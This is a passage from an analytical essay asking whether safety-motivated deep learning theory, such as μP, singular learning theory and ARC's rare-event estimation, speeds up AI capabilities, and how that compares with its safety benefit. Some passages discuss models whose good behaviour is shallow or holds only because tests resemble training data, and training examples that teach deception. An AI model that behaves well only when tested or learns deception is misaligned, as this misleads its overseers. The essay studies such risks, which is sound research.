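which is a straight line down to zero. If the starting weights lie a distance D from the best ones and no gradient is longer than G, this schedule ends within D·G/√T of the lowest loss. A constant rate gives a worse guarantee for the final weights, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of T. Using gradient sizes recorded in an earlier run, the team could refine the schedule further, and a warm-up then appeared without anyone adding it by hand.

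In their tests on ten deep learning problems and several language models, linear decay did better overall than the usual alternatives, including the popular cosine schedule. But practitioners were already using linear decay. Google used it for BERT in 2018, and in 2022 the μTransfer team found that it beat cosine decay in their small GPT-3 proxies. The theory helped explain an existing practice and gave developers a reason to choose it over cosine decay.

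Schaipp and colleagues (2025) then found that the convex bounds follow the loss curves of real language models surprisingly closely, although the loss of a neural network is not convex. The bounds reproduce the sudden drop in loss when the learning rate starts to fall after a long constant phase. They also used the bounds to choose learning rates for longer runs of models with 124 and 210 million parameters, which noticeably improved training. This is a practical use of the theory, but so far only on a small scale.

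A method can also work for reasons other than those in its derivation. Mishchenko and Defazio used convex theory to design Prodigy, an optimizer that finds its own learning rate. Bernstein and Newhouse argue that convexity has nothing to do with why it works. Without its running averages, they say, Prodigy follows the signs of the gradient with a step size that starts tiny and grows quickly until the weights leave the region where the loss is roughly linear.

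### A larger gain from measurement

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2022, a team at DeepMind led by Jordan Hoffmann trained over 400 models and fitted a formula for the loss as a function of model size and data. The formula implied that a developer with more compute should increase both in equal proportion. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens using roughly the same compute.

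DeepMind's formula implies that a model with 35 billion parameters, trained on 700 billion tokens, would match Gopher's loss with 3.4 times less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI published a corrected fit in 2024 that puts the factor closer to 2. Both factors are at or above the top of the range for μP on a single run, and the result came from training many models and fitting a curve.

Earlier measurements had helped cause the problem that DeepMind fixed. A 2020 OpenAI study fitted similar curves and concluded that developers should spend most additional compute on larger models. DeepMind's team blamed this conclusion partly on the study's use of one learning-rate schedule for runs of different lengths. A better theory of schedules might have exposed the mistake sooner, so theory and measurement are less separate than a list of their successes suggests.

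### Theories without a recipe

A generalization bound is an upper limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. In a typical classical bound, the gap in error rate is at most about √(p/m), where p is the number of parameters and m the number of training examples. For a standard image classifier with 25 million parameters and 1.3 million training images, the limit is 4.4, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that ordinary networks can memorize images with random labels, so a bound based only on the network's size cannot explain why the same network generalizes when trained on correct labels.

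Later generalization bounds are tighter, and some give meaningful limits even for language models. But the gap they limit, between training and test performance, is small for a language model that sees most of its text only once. The bounds also certify a model after training, and developers can rarely use them to train a better one. The best counterexample is sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that Foret and colleagues derived partly from a generalization bound in 2020. It looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. It improved many image classifiers, but it needs two gradient calculations per step and has not become standard for training large language models.

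The neural tangent kernel provided an exact description of training in very wide networks and proofs that such networks can fit their data. As a model of real training, it leaves out feature learning. It also scales badly as a practical method, because a million training examples require a table of a trillion pairwise similarities. Arora and colleagues (2019) computed the kernel exactly for a convolutional network and reached 77 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, about six percentage points below the corresponding finite network. The kernel's main effect on practice may have been indirect, since Yang and Hu developed μP partly by asking how a network could avoid the kernel regime.

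Even correcting a theorem about a widely used method may have little effect on practice. In 2018, Reddi and colleagues showed that the original convergence proof for Adam was wrong and proposed AMSGrad, a repaired version of the optimizer. Most developers kept using Adam because it already worked.

### Comparing the cases

| Theory or method | What researchers derived | Change in practice | Measured gain | Would experiment alone have found it? |
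|---|---|---|---|---|
| μP | Learning rates and initial weights for each layer | Some developers copy settings from small models | A few percent over good scaling rules, up to a factor of 2 over poor settings | Probably, one to five years later |
| Gradient noise scale | The largest useful batch | Developers had a reason to raise the batch size during training | 43 to 66 percent fewer steps in small models with later methods, but no less arithmetic | Yes, at about the same time |
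| Muon | The best update for a given spectral norm | Muon replaces AdamW for most weights in some large models | A factor of 1.1 to 2 in compute | Perhaps, but later |
| Schedule theory | Linear decay to zero | More support for an existing habit | Small | Yes, it already had |
| Compute-optimal scaling laws | A formula fitted to experiments | Smaller models, more data | A factor of about 2 to 3.4 in compute | It did |
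| Generalization bounds | Limits on the error on new data | Very little for language models | None established for language models | No common recipe to find |
| Neural tangent kernel | Exact training of very wide networks with fixed features | Very little directly | None; the kernel did worse | No common recipe to find |

Only μP and Muon have both a theory that clearly came first and a measured saving in compute. Their gains overlap, because experiments by Qiu and colleagues showed that part of Muon's advantage depends on scaling its learning rates correctly. Multiplying the two factors in the table would therefore count part of the saving twice.

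### What the useful theories have in common

The theories that affected practice all concern something engineers already have to choose, such as the batch size, learning rate, schedule or optimizer, so a developer can apply them by changing a number or a few lines of code. Signal-propagation theory also concerned such a choice, the size of the initial weights, though it mostly confirmed a rule already in use. A generalization bound, which shows that a model's error on new text is below some limit, usually gives a developer no obvious setting to change.

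A developer can also test these results on small models in days. Tao and colleagues tested one rule that failed, for a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to 4 of 64 experts. Each expert sees a sixteenth of the data on average, so by analogy with the square-root rule for batches, its learning rate should be a quarter of the main one. They tried this at nine learning rates on a model with 2.5 billion parameters. The best loss was 2.878, compared with 2.873 when all layers used the same rate. The difference may be noise, since they ran each setting only once, but the rule showed no benefit, so they dropped it.

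Because engineers can often test a proposed training rule in days, a wrong theory does little damage and a right one spreads quickly. Quick testing also reduces the theory's counterfactual contribution, since engineers can often search for a rule by trial and error instead.

The measure of success is usually training loss, which developers already record and want to lower. They can see that Muon lowers the loss without accepting the theory behind it. A theory about how a model represents its data, or why it generalizes one way and not another, has no such simple test, and people may disagree about whether it has succeeded.

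### How often it happens, and what outsiders can't see

If μP, the noise scale, Muon and schedule theory all count, theory contributed to a training recipe about once every two years from 2018 to 2024. If only the two methods that clearly saved compute count, it did so twice in those seven years. Assuming theorists published a thousand papers a year, which is a guess, that is one clear success for every 3,500 papers. This ratio understates how useful individual papers are, because both methods drew on decades of earlier work.

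These counts probably overstate how often theories of training succeed. The cases were included because they are well known, and a theory that fails its first small test usually goes unpublished. Researchers also tend to explain a successful method mathematically after the fact, as with linear decay, which can make theory look more productive than it was. Gains reported early often shrink when someone tunes the baseline properly.

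Secrecy, on the other hand, could hide some of theory's successes. A company that used theory to find a better training rule in 2025 would have good reason not to publish it, and outsiders are already unsure who uses μP. If companies had kept three such methods secret for every one made public, there would have been eight clear successes in seven years instead of two. But companies hide experimental discoveries as well, so secrecy is weak evidence about theory's share of progress. Anyone can use a published theorem at once, while a secret method helps only its owner until employees leave or competitors rediscover it.

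## How closely safety-motivated theory resembles this work

Microsoft's researchers developed μP to make training more efficient, so its success is not direct evidence about research done for safety. The speed-up argument therefore depends on its fifth premise, that safety-motivated theory is similar enough to the theory behind μP to produce gains of the same kind.

A safety-motivated theory resembles μP in the way that matters for capability risk if it shares the features that made μP usable. μP concerned settings that developers must choose anyway, they could test it on small models in days, and they could measure its success by the training loss. Sharing μP's mathematics is neither necessary nor sufficient for a theory to have these features.

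### Singular learning theory and the choice of data

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed singular learning theory (SLT) for over two decades. Hoogland uses a dead neuron to show how different weights can give the same function. If a ReLU unit's input is negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero, and the next layer can multiply that output by any number without changing what the network computes. The equally good solutions then form a line or a surface instead of an isolated point.

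The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how freely the weights can vary around a solution without changing the loss much. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss falls roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

A toy model has two weights, whose displacements from a solution are a and b, each ranging from −1 to 1. At one solution, the unit works and the loss rises by a² + b². At another, the unit is dead, so b has no effect and the loss rises by only a².

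| | Rise in loss | Area where the rise is below ε | Area at ε = 0.01 | Area at ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working unit | a² + b² | π·ε | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| Dead unit | a² | 4·√ε | 0.4 | 0.04 | ½ |

Making the tolerance a hundred times stricter shrinks the area a hundredfold for the working unit but only tenfold for the dead one. The solution with the dead unit therefore has the lower λ and counts as simpler, although both solutions have two weights. When every weight matters independently, as in the first row, λ is half the number of weights.

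SLT uses λ to predict which solution a Bayesian learner prefers. Such a learner spreads its belief over all possible weights and revises it as examples arrive. As *You Are What You Eat* explains, after n examples it favours the region with the lowest value of approximately

n·L + λ·log n

where L is the average loss at the best point of the region. Suppose the working unit lowers the loss by 0.01. It then gains 0.01·n and pays an extra ½·log n for its complexity. The two amounts are equal at about 280 examples. With fewer examples the learner prefers the simpler, less accurate solution, and with more it prefers the accurate one. (The formula leaves out smaller terms, which would move the crossing point.)

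This formula contains no learning rate, width or optimizer. SLT takes the number of examples to infinity with the network fixed, whereas the theory behind μP takes the network's width to infinity with the number of training steps fixed. Most SLT results also describe Bayesian learners, not networks trained with SGD, which may end up at weights with low probability under the Bayesian posterior. Hoogland treats the Bayesian results as predictions to check against ordinary networks.

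So far researchers have used λ and related quantities mostly to observe training. Hoogland's organisation, Timaeus, works on developmental interpretability, which means trying to understand a network by studying the stages in which its internal structure forms. Small language models first learn which words follow each other, then longer phrases, and later how to repeat a pattern from earlier in the text (called induction) and how to match nested brackets. The group has also distinguished the attention heads that carry out induction from the rest by measuring how each head responds when a piece of text receives more weight in the data.

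Timaeus wants to steer training as well as observe it, which brings it closer to capabilities research. In his 2025 talk, Hoogland argued that every practical alignment technique is an existing deep learning technique with different data. Reinforcement learning, for example, improves mathematical reasoning if an automatic checker supplies the reward, and makes behaviour more agreeable if the reward comes from human preferences. If he is right, a method for finding the data that make a model honest should also help find the data that make it good at mathematics. His long-term goal, which he calls "patterning", is to design changes to the training data that give a model the values, capabilities and goals its developer wants.

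Data selection is therefore the most likely route from SLT to a training gain. Timaeus has developed a Bayesian influence function, which estimates how giving one training example more weight would change the loss on another. Hoogland believed it predicted the results of retraining on a modified dataset at least as well as any existing method. A developer could use these estimates to find the examples that lower the loss on a benchmark and discard those that contribute nothing. Hoogland also described an experiment in which a colleague tried to remove a particular feature from a model by editing its training data.

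He reported no case in which these tools had made a model stronger or reduced the compute needed to train it. Later work may have gone further. Even then, large developers already select data by experiment, so the theory would have to improve on their methods to speed anything up.

### Learning mechanics

The programme that Simon, Kunin and their co-authors call learning mechanics resembles μP most closely, because it includes μP. Simon and colleagues cite infinite-width limits and hyperparameter transfer as evidence that a theory of deep learning is emerging. The programme's concrete goals include much less hyperparameter tuning, predictive tools for designing datasets, and rigorous foundations for AI safety work. They also want faster convergence and better performance for the same compute and data. A training gain would therefore be a stated aim of the programme rather than a capabilities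 externality, and a safety researcher who joined would be working with people who want that gain.

The paper describes two expected safety benefits of a theory of deep learning. Governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and a theory could identify the quantities worth measuring. A theory could also support mechanistic interpretability, the search for features and algorithms inside trained networks. Researchers in that field often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, or is active on only a small fraction of inputs. A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold.

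Whether a given result would help developers as well depends on the question it answers. Simon and colleagues list ten open directions. Some of them mainly concern interpretability, such as how to define a feature and in what sense separately trained models learn similar representations. Others concern decisions in every large training run:

- Can theory eliminate all hyperparameters?
- What makes an optimizer good?
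- Can theory predict the exponent of a scaling law before anyone trains a model?

Answering the last of these questions could save a developer a lot of compute. Suppose two candidate datasets give the same loss in a small run, but the loss falls with compute to the power −0.05 on one and −0.06 on the other. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the second dataset gives a loss about 7 percent lower. The developer would need four times as much compute to reach that loss with the first dataset. A theory that derived the exponents from the statistics of the data would identify the better dataset at once. It would also help safety researchers, regulators and anyone else who wants to forecast how good future systems will be. According to Simon and colleagues, no existing theory can reliably predict these exponents in realistic settings, and a developer can already estimate them from a series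 of small runs.

A theory can be about a training setting without being useful to developers. One of the paper's best examples concerns the learning rate η and the sharpness of the loss, which is its largest curvature in any direction. Near the minimum of a loss with curvature s, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − η·s. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away. With a learning rate of 0.01, this happens when the sharpness is above 200. In experiments that use the whole dataset for every step, the sharpness typically rises to 2/η and then hovers there, and training doesn't diverge.

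Theorists have since explained much of this behaviour. The oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, and the path of training closely follows a smooth descent with a penalty on curvature. This explains much of what the learning rate does, but it does not show which learning rate a developer should choose. Theorists also have not fully extended the explanation to small random batches or to optimizers like Adam, both of which developers of language models use.

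Practical uses of theory are easier to document in the wider field of deep learning theory than in SLT. They include hyperparameter transfer and optimizers such as Muon. Simon and colleagues also mention data-attribution methods based on the neural tangent kernel. The kernel is a poor model of real training, but it led to tools of the same general kind as Timaeus's influence function. Because all these methods came from the wider field, they aren't evidence that safety-motivated work in particular leads to training gains. But Simon and colleagues believe that SLT researchers are pursuing the same goal with a different toolkit, and they encourage the two groups to share tools. Which group was motivated by safety will matter less as they share more.

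The paper might delay such gains by advising newcomers to value understanding over benchmark scores and not to add an engineering benefit just to make a paper look relevant. It still predicts that fundamental science will eventually improve performance.

### Estimating a network's behaviour without running it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, studies the outputs of wide networks. It wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if this happens too rarely to appear in any test. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so seeing one case would take about 10¹⁸ runs on random inputs. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with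 about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

Developers could then train a model to make the estimated probability as low as possible. ARC wants to compute the estimate with an algorithm that takes an explanation of the network's structure as input. Such an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, which sets this work apart from most interpretability research.

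ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm do at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on the simplest case, plain layered networks with random weights. They estimated a network's average output over random inputs without running any inputs through it.

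Their method tracks the distribution of activations from layer to layer through its cumulants, a series of quantities that starts with the means and covariances. Higher cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. In a wide random network, each unit sums many small contributions, so the distribution is close to normal and a few cumulants describe it well. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error falls as 1/n^K, where n is the width. With K = 3, doubling the width makes the error eight times smaller.

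In networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling over a wide range of compute budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. They did especially well on rare events. With about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 percent, where sampling would usually have found no cases. The advantage shrank with depth, and with eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

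ARC's method and μP both rely on the limit of large width and build on earlier work about wide random networks, but they use the limit for different purposes. The signal-propagation theory behind μP averages over random weights, which shows how a typical network behaves and therefore how large its initial weights should be. Wu and colleagues fix the weights and average over inputs, so their results describe one particular network and don't give a developer a rule for building the next one.

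Wu and colleagues' guarantees also assume random weights, so they don't cover the correlations between weights and activations that training creates. μP's learning rates depend on those correlations.

A training gain could still come from what ARC calls mechanistic training, which applies gradient descent to a loss estimated from the weights, without drawing samples. Wu and colleagues tried this by training a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, but was slightly less efficient than SGD with similar arithmetic per step. The current method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs. Board games, formal mathematics and simulated environments could provide one, but nobody has one for internet text.

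Wu and colleagues hope that further work will greatly improve training efficiency when rare events dominate the loss. A developer with no interest in safety might want that too, for example to make a system more reliable. But the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the project is a long way from frontier models. It compares the project to a proof by induction in which random networks are part of the base case, and says the step to trained networks is likely to be much harder. Earlier experiments with small transformers give some idea of the difficulty. *Low probability estimation* reports that methods that looked inside the model beat naive sampling in those experiments, but the team then moved to simpler random networks.

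The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would also accept a method that makes training more expensive. In one version of its conjecture, finding the explanation may take as long as training the model, which would double the total time. ARC considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. A developer who cared only about capabilities would have no reason to accept the added expense unless the resulting model were considerably better.

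The organisation's plans could change this. In *Returning to ARC*, its returning executive director expects it to grow rapidly and will focus on explaining network behaviour and using those explanations to detect and correct misalignment.

### Distance from the settings developers choose

The table compares the programmes with μP. Only the row on limits concerns the mathematics, and its entries poorly predict those in the rows below.

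| | μP | Singular learning theory | Learning mechanics | ARC's estimation work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object of study | Size of updates during training | Geometry of the loss around solutions | The training process and its results | Outputs of one given network |
| What grows in the limit | Width | Number of examples | Width, depth or other quantities | Width |
| Intended output | Learning rates and initial weights | Ways to read and shape what a model learns | A general theory for engineering and safety | Estimates of rare, harmful behaviour |
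| Most likely training gain | Hyperparameter transfer | Data selection | Better optimizers, less tuning, forecasts from small runs | Efficient training on rare events |
| Documented conversion | Yes | None reported by Hoogland | Yes, in the earlier work it builds on | None; one small test was slightly worse than SGD |

Someone might object that most safety-motivated theory could never improve training as μP did, because it describes what a network has learned rather than how to train one. A developer who knows which attention heads carry out induction still doesn't know what batch size to use. Simon and colleagues make a related point when they compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. On this view, much safety research is several levels removed from the equations of training. Generalization bounds also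 describe finished models, which supports the objection.

The local learning coefficient (λ) has the same limitation. A developer who finds that one model has a lower λ than another knows that it is simpler in a precise sense, but not how to improve either model. The developer could try to build an optimizer that steers toward solutions with a low λ. Sharpness-aware minimization already does something similar but cruder. But estimating λ requires many evaluations of the loss around a solution, so an optimizer that did this at every step would probably be even slower than sharpness-aware minimization.

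But μP began with a question about what networks learn: whether a very wide network's internal representation changes during training. The objection can still hold if we distinguish how much a representation changes from what it contains. Yang and Hu needed only the amount of change, which depends on the sizes of weights and updates. It would take more steps to derive a learning rate from a theory of which features a model has learned, or of whether those features amount to honesty.

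The distinction does not rule out capability risk from work on data. A developer must choose the training data as well as the learning rate, and the data determine much of what a model's representation contains. She can test a proposed selection quickly by training one small model with it and another without it, then comparing their losses. Data selection therefore has all the features that made μP usable, even though SLT shares little mathematics with Tensor Programs.

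Resemblance to μP thus varies more between projects than between programmes. Within Timaeus, a study that uses λ to locate the stages of training is far from being a training recipe, but one that predicts the effect of removing particular examples is close to it, whether those examples teach deception or merely waste compute. Hoogland claimed good results for the prediction step. A developer would still have to find out whether selecting data this way beats the filters already in use, and how much compute the influence estimates use.

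## Whether the speed-up outweighs the safety benefit

A project can carry some capability risk and still be worth doing, so the last premise of the speed-up argument is that the harm of reaching dangerous AI sooner outweighs what the theory contributes to safety. Nobody has measured either, and people who take a position rely mostly on their beliefs about what capabilities research and alignment research each lack.

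### Murfet's case for taking the risk

In 2024, Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, asked Daniel Murfet about a worry concerning singular learning theory (SLT). The worry is that a better theory of deep learning might be at least as useful for causing a catastrophe as for preventing one, and if so, people who want to prevent one should avoid working on it. Murfet had discussed this at length with colleagues and was still very uncertain, but he tentatively favored going ahead.

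He argued that capabilities had so far advanced with essentially no need for theory. Clever people worked on deep learning, but he thought it succeeded because it was in some sense easy, at least compared with the theory that advances in mathematics or physics can require. He also thought that experiments had not helped alignment much, though he acknowledged that the large labs disagreed and might be right. If he is right about both capabilities and alignment, giving up theory would hardly slow capabilities and might leave alignment unsolved.

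Murfet also has a reason to think alignment is a different kind of problem. Developers mostly align a model by changing its training data, a point that *You Are What You Eat* makes too. Some patterns in data explain far more than others. A model that sees many scenes might learn to count, and then learn arithmetic, because arithmetic explains so much of what it sees. Reasoning and planning may be deep patterns of this kind, while the good behaviour that developers add through special training examples may be shallow. If the shallow pattern breaks first in unfamiliar situations, the model stays competent but stops behaving well. Murfet, who takes this idea from the alignment researcher Nate Soares, hopes that SLT will one day measure how robust or fragile a model's structures are, but he admits that this hope doesn't have much support yet.

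In an earlier forum comment, Murfet wrote more bluntly that people seem to know enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly systems that match humans at most intellectual work) but not enough to align it, so researchers have to take some risks. He added that theory might help capabilities by raising scaling exponents, or by showing how to give smaller models abilities that now appear only in large ones. Engineers didn't need thermodynamics to build steam engines, he wrote, but it helped them once the engines had become too big and complex for tinkering. Hoogland uses the steam-engine comparison to argue for SLT, but it also supports the worry that SLT could advance capabilities.

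Murfet said he would reconsider if capabilities stalled, because a theory of how data shapes a model's structure might then help developers design better architectures and resume progress. He sees this as the main way SLT could do harm. He would be more worried if the laboratories' experimental methods were meanwhile solving the core problems of alignment, because theory would then be needed only to advance capabilities. He also warned that his answer could look foolish within six months, because experiments yield insight roughly in proportion to the work, while one theoretical breakthrough can explain many things at once.

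### Filan's four cases and the progress of 2026

Filan sorted the possibilities by whether a lack of theory holds back capabilities, alignment, both or neither.

| What a lack of theory holds back | What follows for a safety researcher |
|---|---|
| Alignment only | Theory is very valuable |
| Capabilities only | Theory is harmful (Filan joked about erasing linear algebra from the world) |
| Both | Compare how fast theory would advance each |
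| Neither | Compare the rates here too, though less is at stake |

Murfet is betting on the first row. The bet has two halves, and only the half about capabilities is easy to check.

Capabilities had not stalled by October 2026. In the two years after the interview, new models kept improving on tests of mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning, and could complete much longer tasks. Theory made some contribution to this, since developers trained some large models with Muon or a version of μP. But these methods reduced the compute needed for training that developers could already do, and Simon and colleagues wrote in 2026 that practical methods still came largely from trial and error. So far, Murfet's condition for changing his mind has not been met.

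Spending on training also grew quickly, so this evidence shows only that developers can do without theory while they can pay for more compute each year. If budgets stop growing, developers will have to get further improvement from efficiency or new ideas, and theory may then matter much more to them. A funder who relies on Murfet's argument should therefore watch for a year in which the best models hardly improve, or laboratories start hiring theorists to get past a specific obstacle.

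The alignment half has no comparable measure. A model may behave well in every test because training gave it robustly good aims, or because the tests resemble its training data. Murfet worries that these two cases look the same until conditions change. Filan noted that many people who are optimistic about alignment think the key is in the data and developers only need to find a way to use it. Years of good behaviour in deployed systems would support this view but would not establish how more capable systems would behave.

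The four cases are also about theory as a whole, but an individual researcher can choose to study which behaviours persist when the data changes and leave the prediction of scaling exponents to others.

### Judging research by its balance of safety and capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika set a stricter standard than Murfet. They want researchers to show that their work improves safety by more than ordinary progress would have.

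Their example is anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike the training data. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this, so a researcher who improves both along the usual trend adds only what the rest of the field would have supplied anyway. Improving detection without changing accuracy makes models safer than they would have been by default.

Learning from human preferences does worse by this standard. Users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences in tasks such as summarization and code generation can amount to making a model more capable in general, even if researchers call those preferences human values. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather models learn about lasting human values, such as knowledge and friendship.

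They reject the objection that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study the problems of advanced systems. They argue that many neglected safety problems don't require it, and that plenty of other people are already advancing capabilities, so safety researchers can wait and use the results. They are also unconvinced that a well-meaning group should race ahead and build strong AI first, because they doubt anyone could reliably hold such a lead.

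Ranking projects by their ratio of safety to capabilities can favor a small project over a larger one that does more net good. Suppose project A adds 2 units of safety and 0.1 units of capability, while project B adds 10 and 1. A has the better ratio, 20 against 10. But if each unit of capability cancels out 3 units of safety, A has a net value of 1.7 and B has a net value of 7. B remains the better project until each unit of capability cancels out about nine units of safety.

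The standard is hard to apply to a theorem, which has no safety or capabilities score. Elsewhere in the same paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika call it simplistic to require that all work reduce risk directly, because accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes. On this view, a better understanding of training could count as an indirect contribution to safety, but any indirect contribution to capabilities should then count as well.

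Researchers could apply the standard later, when someone turns a theorem into a tool. For example, a team that uses an influence function to find training examples that teach deception could also measure how much compute the same function saves as an ordinary data filter. But to measure this capabilities externality, the team has to build a working data filter, and publishing a good result would create the externality.

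Some critics reject the idea of weighing the speed-up against the safety benefit. In the discussion of *The case for stopping AI safety research*, one commenter writes that "Alignment IS capabilities research" and that the easy way to be safe from a dangerous machine is not to build it. The first claim applies to methods that make a product obey its owner, but much less to estimating the risk of rare catastrophes, since a developer can sell a model without those estimates. The second is sound advice for anyone who could prevent the machine from being built, but a theorist would not prevent it by giving up theory.

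### How far human feedback sped up AI

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs they would rate highly. Safety researchers helped develop RLHF, which was later used to train ChatGPT. They have since tried to estimate how much their work accelerated AI, and the speed-up argument requires the same kind of estimate.

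Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defends his work on RLHF at OpenAI. In a footnote added long afterwards, he gives what he calls a wild guess that his involvement in RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days.

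He starts from a general argument that also applies to theory. Safety researchers are a small share of the field, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each additional person in a crowded field adds less than the one before. Their incidental contribution to capabilities should therefore be a small part of the total, unless the details of a particular case show otherwise. For RLHF, he thought that simply training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway.

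Christiano also doubts that holding back useful methods improves safety much, because people would underestimate AI systems for longer, and progress would be faster and more abrupt once they noticed. Slower growth in spending now would also leave more room for rapid growth later. He expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous, so losing a day in 2018 matters less than losing one near the end.

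In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disputed its numbers. He estimated that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion, when total investment was between $200 billion and $500 billion a year. Christiano first called the $10 billion unreasonable, then largely accepted it once he saw how broadly Habryka was counting. Christiano still guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, AGI would arrive only one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money went more directly towards AGI than most AI investment and because the release had set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

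How much of this was due to RLHF depends on what would have replaced it. Habryka credited the method with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano thought that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that the public had responded mainly to a convenient chatbot that anyone could use. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he believed had been trained without RLHF and which behaved so badly that he called it economically unviable. Another participant blamed its behavior on poor training data. These people were well informed and the event had already happened, yet their estimates of its effect differ by a factor of between 2 and 16, so estimates for a theory that nobody has yet applied should have much wider margins.

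One of Christiano's arguments about RLHF does not apply to deep learning theory. He says that RLHF made systems more useful without adding much to the capabilities that bear directly on risk, so it accelerated progress only indirectly, through commercial interest. A training gain like μP's lowers the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, without making a chatbot more pleasant to use. A safety researcher could therefore accept his defence of RLHF and, without contradiction, worry more about a smaller gain in training efficiency.

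### What μP offers safety researchers

If μP also made safety research better, that would offset some of the speed-up. It might do so because most safety researchers can't train large models, so they run experiments on small ones and hope that the results carry over. Suppose a team trains models of five sizes and finds that the largest is less honest than the others. If the learning rate suited the small models but was too high for the large one, poor training may explain the result, rather than size. Hyperparameter transfer removes this alternative explanation without a hyperparameter search at each size.

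Transfer also lets researchers reproduce a large model's training failures in a small one. It helps them predict what the next generation of models will do, because those predictions depend on smooth trends across model sizes, which badly chosen hyperparameters obscure.

Lawrence Chan has become more sympathetic to deep learning theory, but he is not convinced that any of this matters much. He thinks μP has little direct relevance to safety, except that it may discourage people from using the neural tangent kernel as their model of a real network. He doubts that many people were doing so.

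Chan is mostly right. Honesty and deception depend on what a model's activations represent, while μP controls their size. Transfer makes training loss comparable across model sizes, but a model can acquire a dangerous ability while its loss falls smoothly. μP does help small experiments, but a fitted hyperparameter law can supply much of the same benefit. Its help to safety, like its help to capabilities, should therefore be discounted for what would have happened anyway. Developers also apply the speed-up to runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while an outside safety team applies it to runs it could already afford. The safety benefit probably offsets only a small part of whatever harm the speed-up did.

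This has little bearing on SLT or the Alignment Research Center's estimation work. The safety case for both rests on what they might help researchers learn about a model's behaviour, and μP was not designed for that purpose.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A rough calculation shows which disagreements matter. All its inputs are invented. Suppose that a programme of safety-motivated theory has a 10 percent chance of converting into a training gain that developers use. Suppose that the gain would bring dangerous AI forward by 30 days if nobody else could have supplied it, and that the programme's counterfactual contribution is 30 percent. The expected speed-up is

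0.10 × 0.30 × 30 days = 0.9 days

This average combines a 90 percent chance of no effect with a 10 percent chance of nine days. If the compute developers can afford grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, as the cost of frontier training runs has, 30 days equal an efficiency gain of about 7 percent.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the other two as they were.

| Input | Range | Expected speed-up |
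|---|---|---|
| Chance of conversion | 1 to 50 percent | 0.09 to 4.5 days |
| Counterfactual contribution | 10 to 90 percent | 0.3 to 2.7 days |
| Size of the speed-up | 3 to 300 days | 0.09 to 9 days |

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, doubling any of them doubles the result. The size of the speed-up therefore affects the result most, since it has the widest range of plausible values. Its upper end is plausible because halving the compute needed for a given result would amount to a speed-up of about 290 days. The counterfactual contribution has the least effect in the table, though its lower limit may be too high for a gain that arrives early. If competitors find a substitute long before dangerous systems appear, they will have caught up by then, and only the indirect effects of the extra money and experience will remain.

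How much a 0.9-day speed-up matters depends on how much a day of preparation reduces the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose that one more year of preparation would lower that risk by one percentage point. Losing 0.9 days would then raise it by about 0.0025 points, or one in 40,000. Suppose also that the programme has a 5 percent chance of producing something that lowers the risk by half a point. Its expected benefit is then a reduction of 0.025 points, ten times the increase in risk from the speed-up. The two would be equal at an expected speed-up of 9.1 days.

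No single change in the table reaches that threshold, and only a speed-up of 300 days comes close. Two changes together can easily exceed it. For example, with a 50 percent chance of conversion and a speed-up of 300 days, the expected loss is 45 days.

The estimate of the safety benefit is at least as important. If the chance of success were 0.5 percent instead of 5, the break-even point would fall to 0.9 days and the programme would be barely worth doing. If the chance were still 5 percent but an extra year were worth five points of risk instead of one, the break-even point would be 1.8 days. People who argue only about whether a theory might contribute to capabilities therefore overlook the safety benefit, which may be the more uncertain of the two.

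The example can also represent Murfet's main fear. Suppose that capabilities have stalled, and that there is a 1 percent chance that the theory ends a standstill that would otherwise have lasted five more years. With a counterfactual contribution of 50 percent, the expected speed-up is

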